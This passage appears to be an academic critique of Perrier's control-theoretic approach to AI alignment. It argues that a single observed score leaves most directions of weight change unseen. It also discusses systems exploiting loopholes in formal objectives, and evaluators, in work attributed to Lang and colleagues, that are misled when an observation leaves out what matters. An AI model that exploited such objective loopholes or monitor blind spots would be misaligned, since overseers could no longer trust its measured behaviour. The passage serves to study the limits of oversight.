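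The tools developed for stealthy attacks show that the score in this example cannot distinguish some sets of weights. With two weights and c = (1, 1), the score is the sum of the weights, so (0, 0) and (3, −3) both score 0. Observing the score over time does not help, because nothing in the model makes one weight influence the other, and the filter's uncertainty about the difference between the weights grows with each noisy step. With billions of weights and a single score, almost every independent direction of change in the weights leaves the score the same. The model also treats the weights as the unknown, when developers can read them exactly but do not know what they will make the system do.

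Perrier presents the model as a toy and answers several objections to the wider programme. Some critics object that language models are too large and nonlinear. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, and that even rough models can give useful bounds. Critics also warn that systems may exploit loopholes in a formal objective. Perrier responds that every optimization method has this problem, and that worst-case methods can allow for it. Others prefer to learn from experiments and gradual deployment, which Perrier accepts as long as a formal framework guides them.

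The reply about loopholes is only partly convincing. A worst-case method protects against the possibilities its designer included, but the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' examples goes wrong because the observation leaves out something that matters. The reply about complexity depends on a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, because robust control guarantees performance only within such a limit. Perrier does not give one for a language model.
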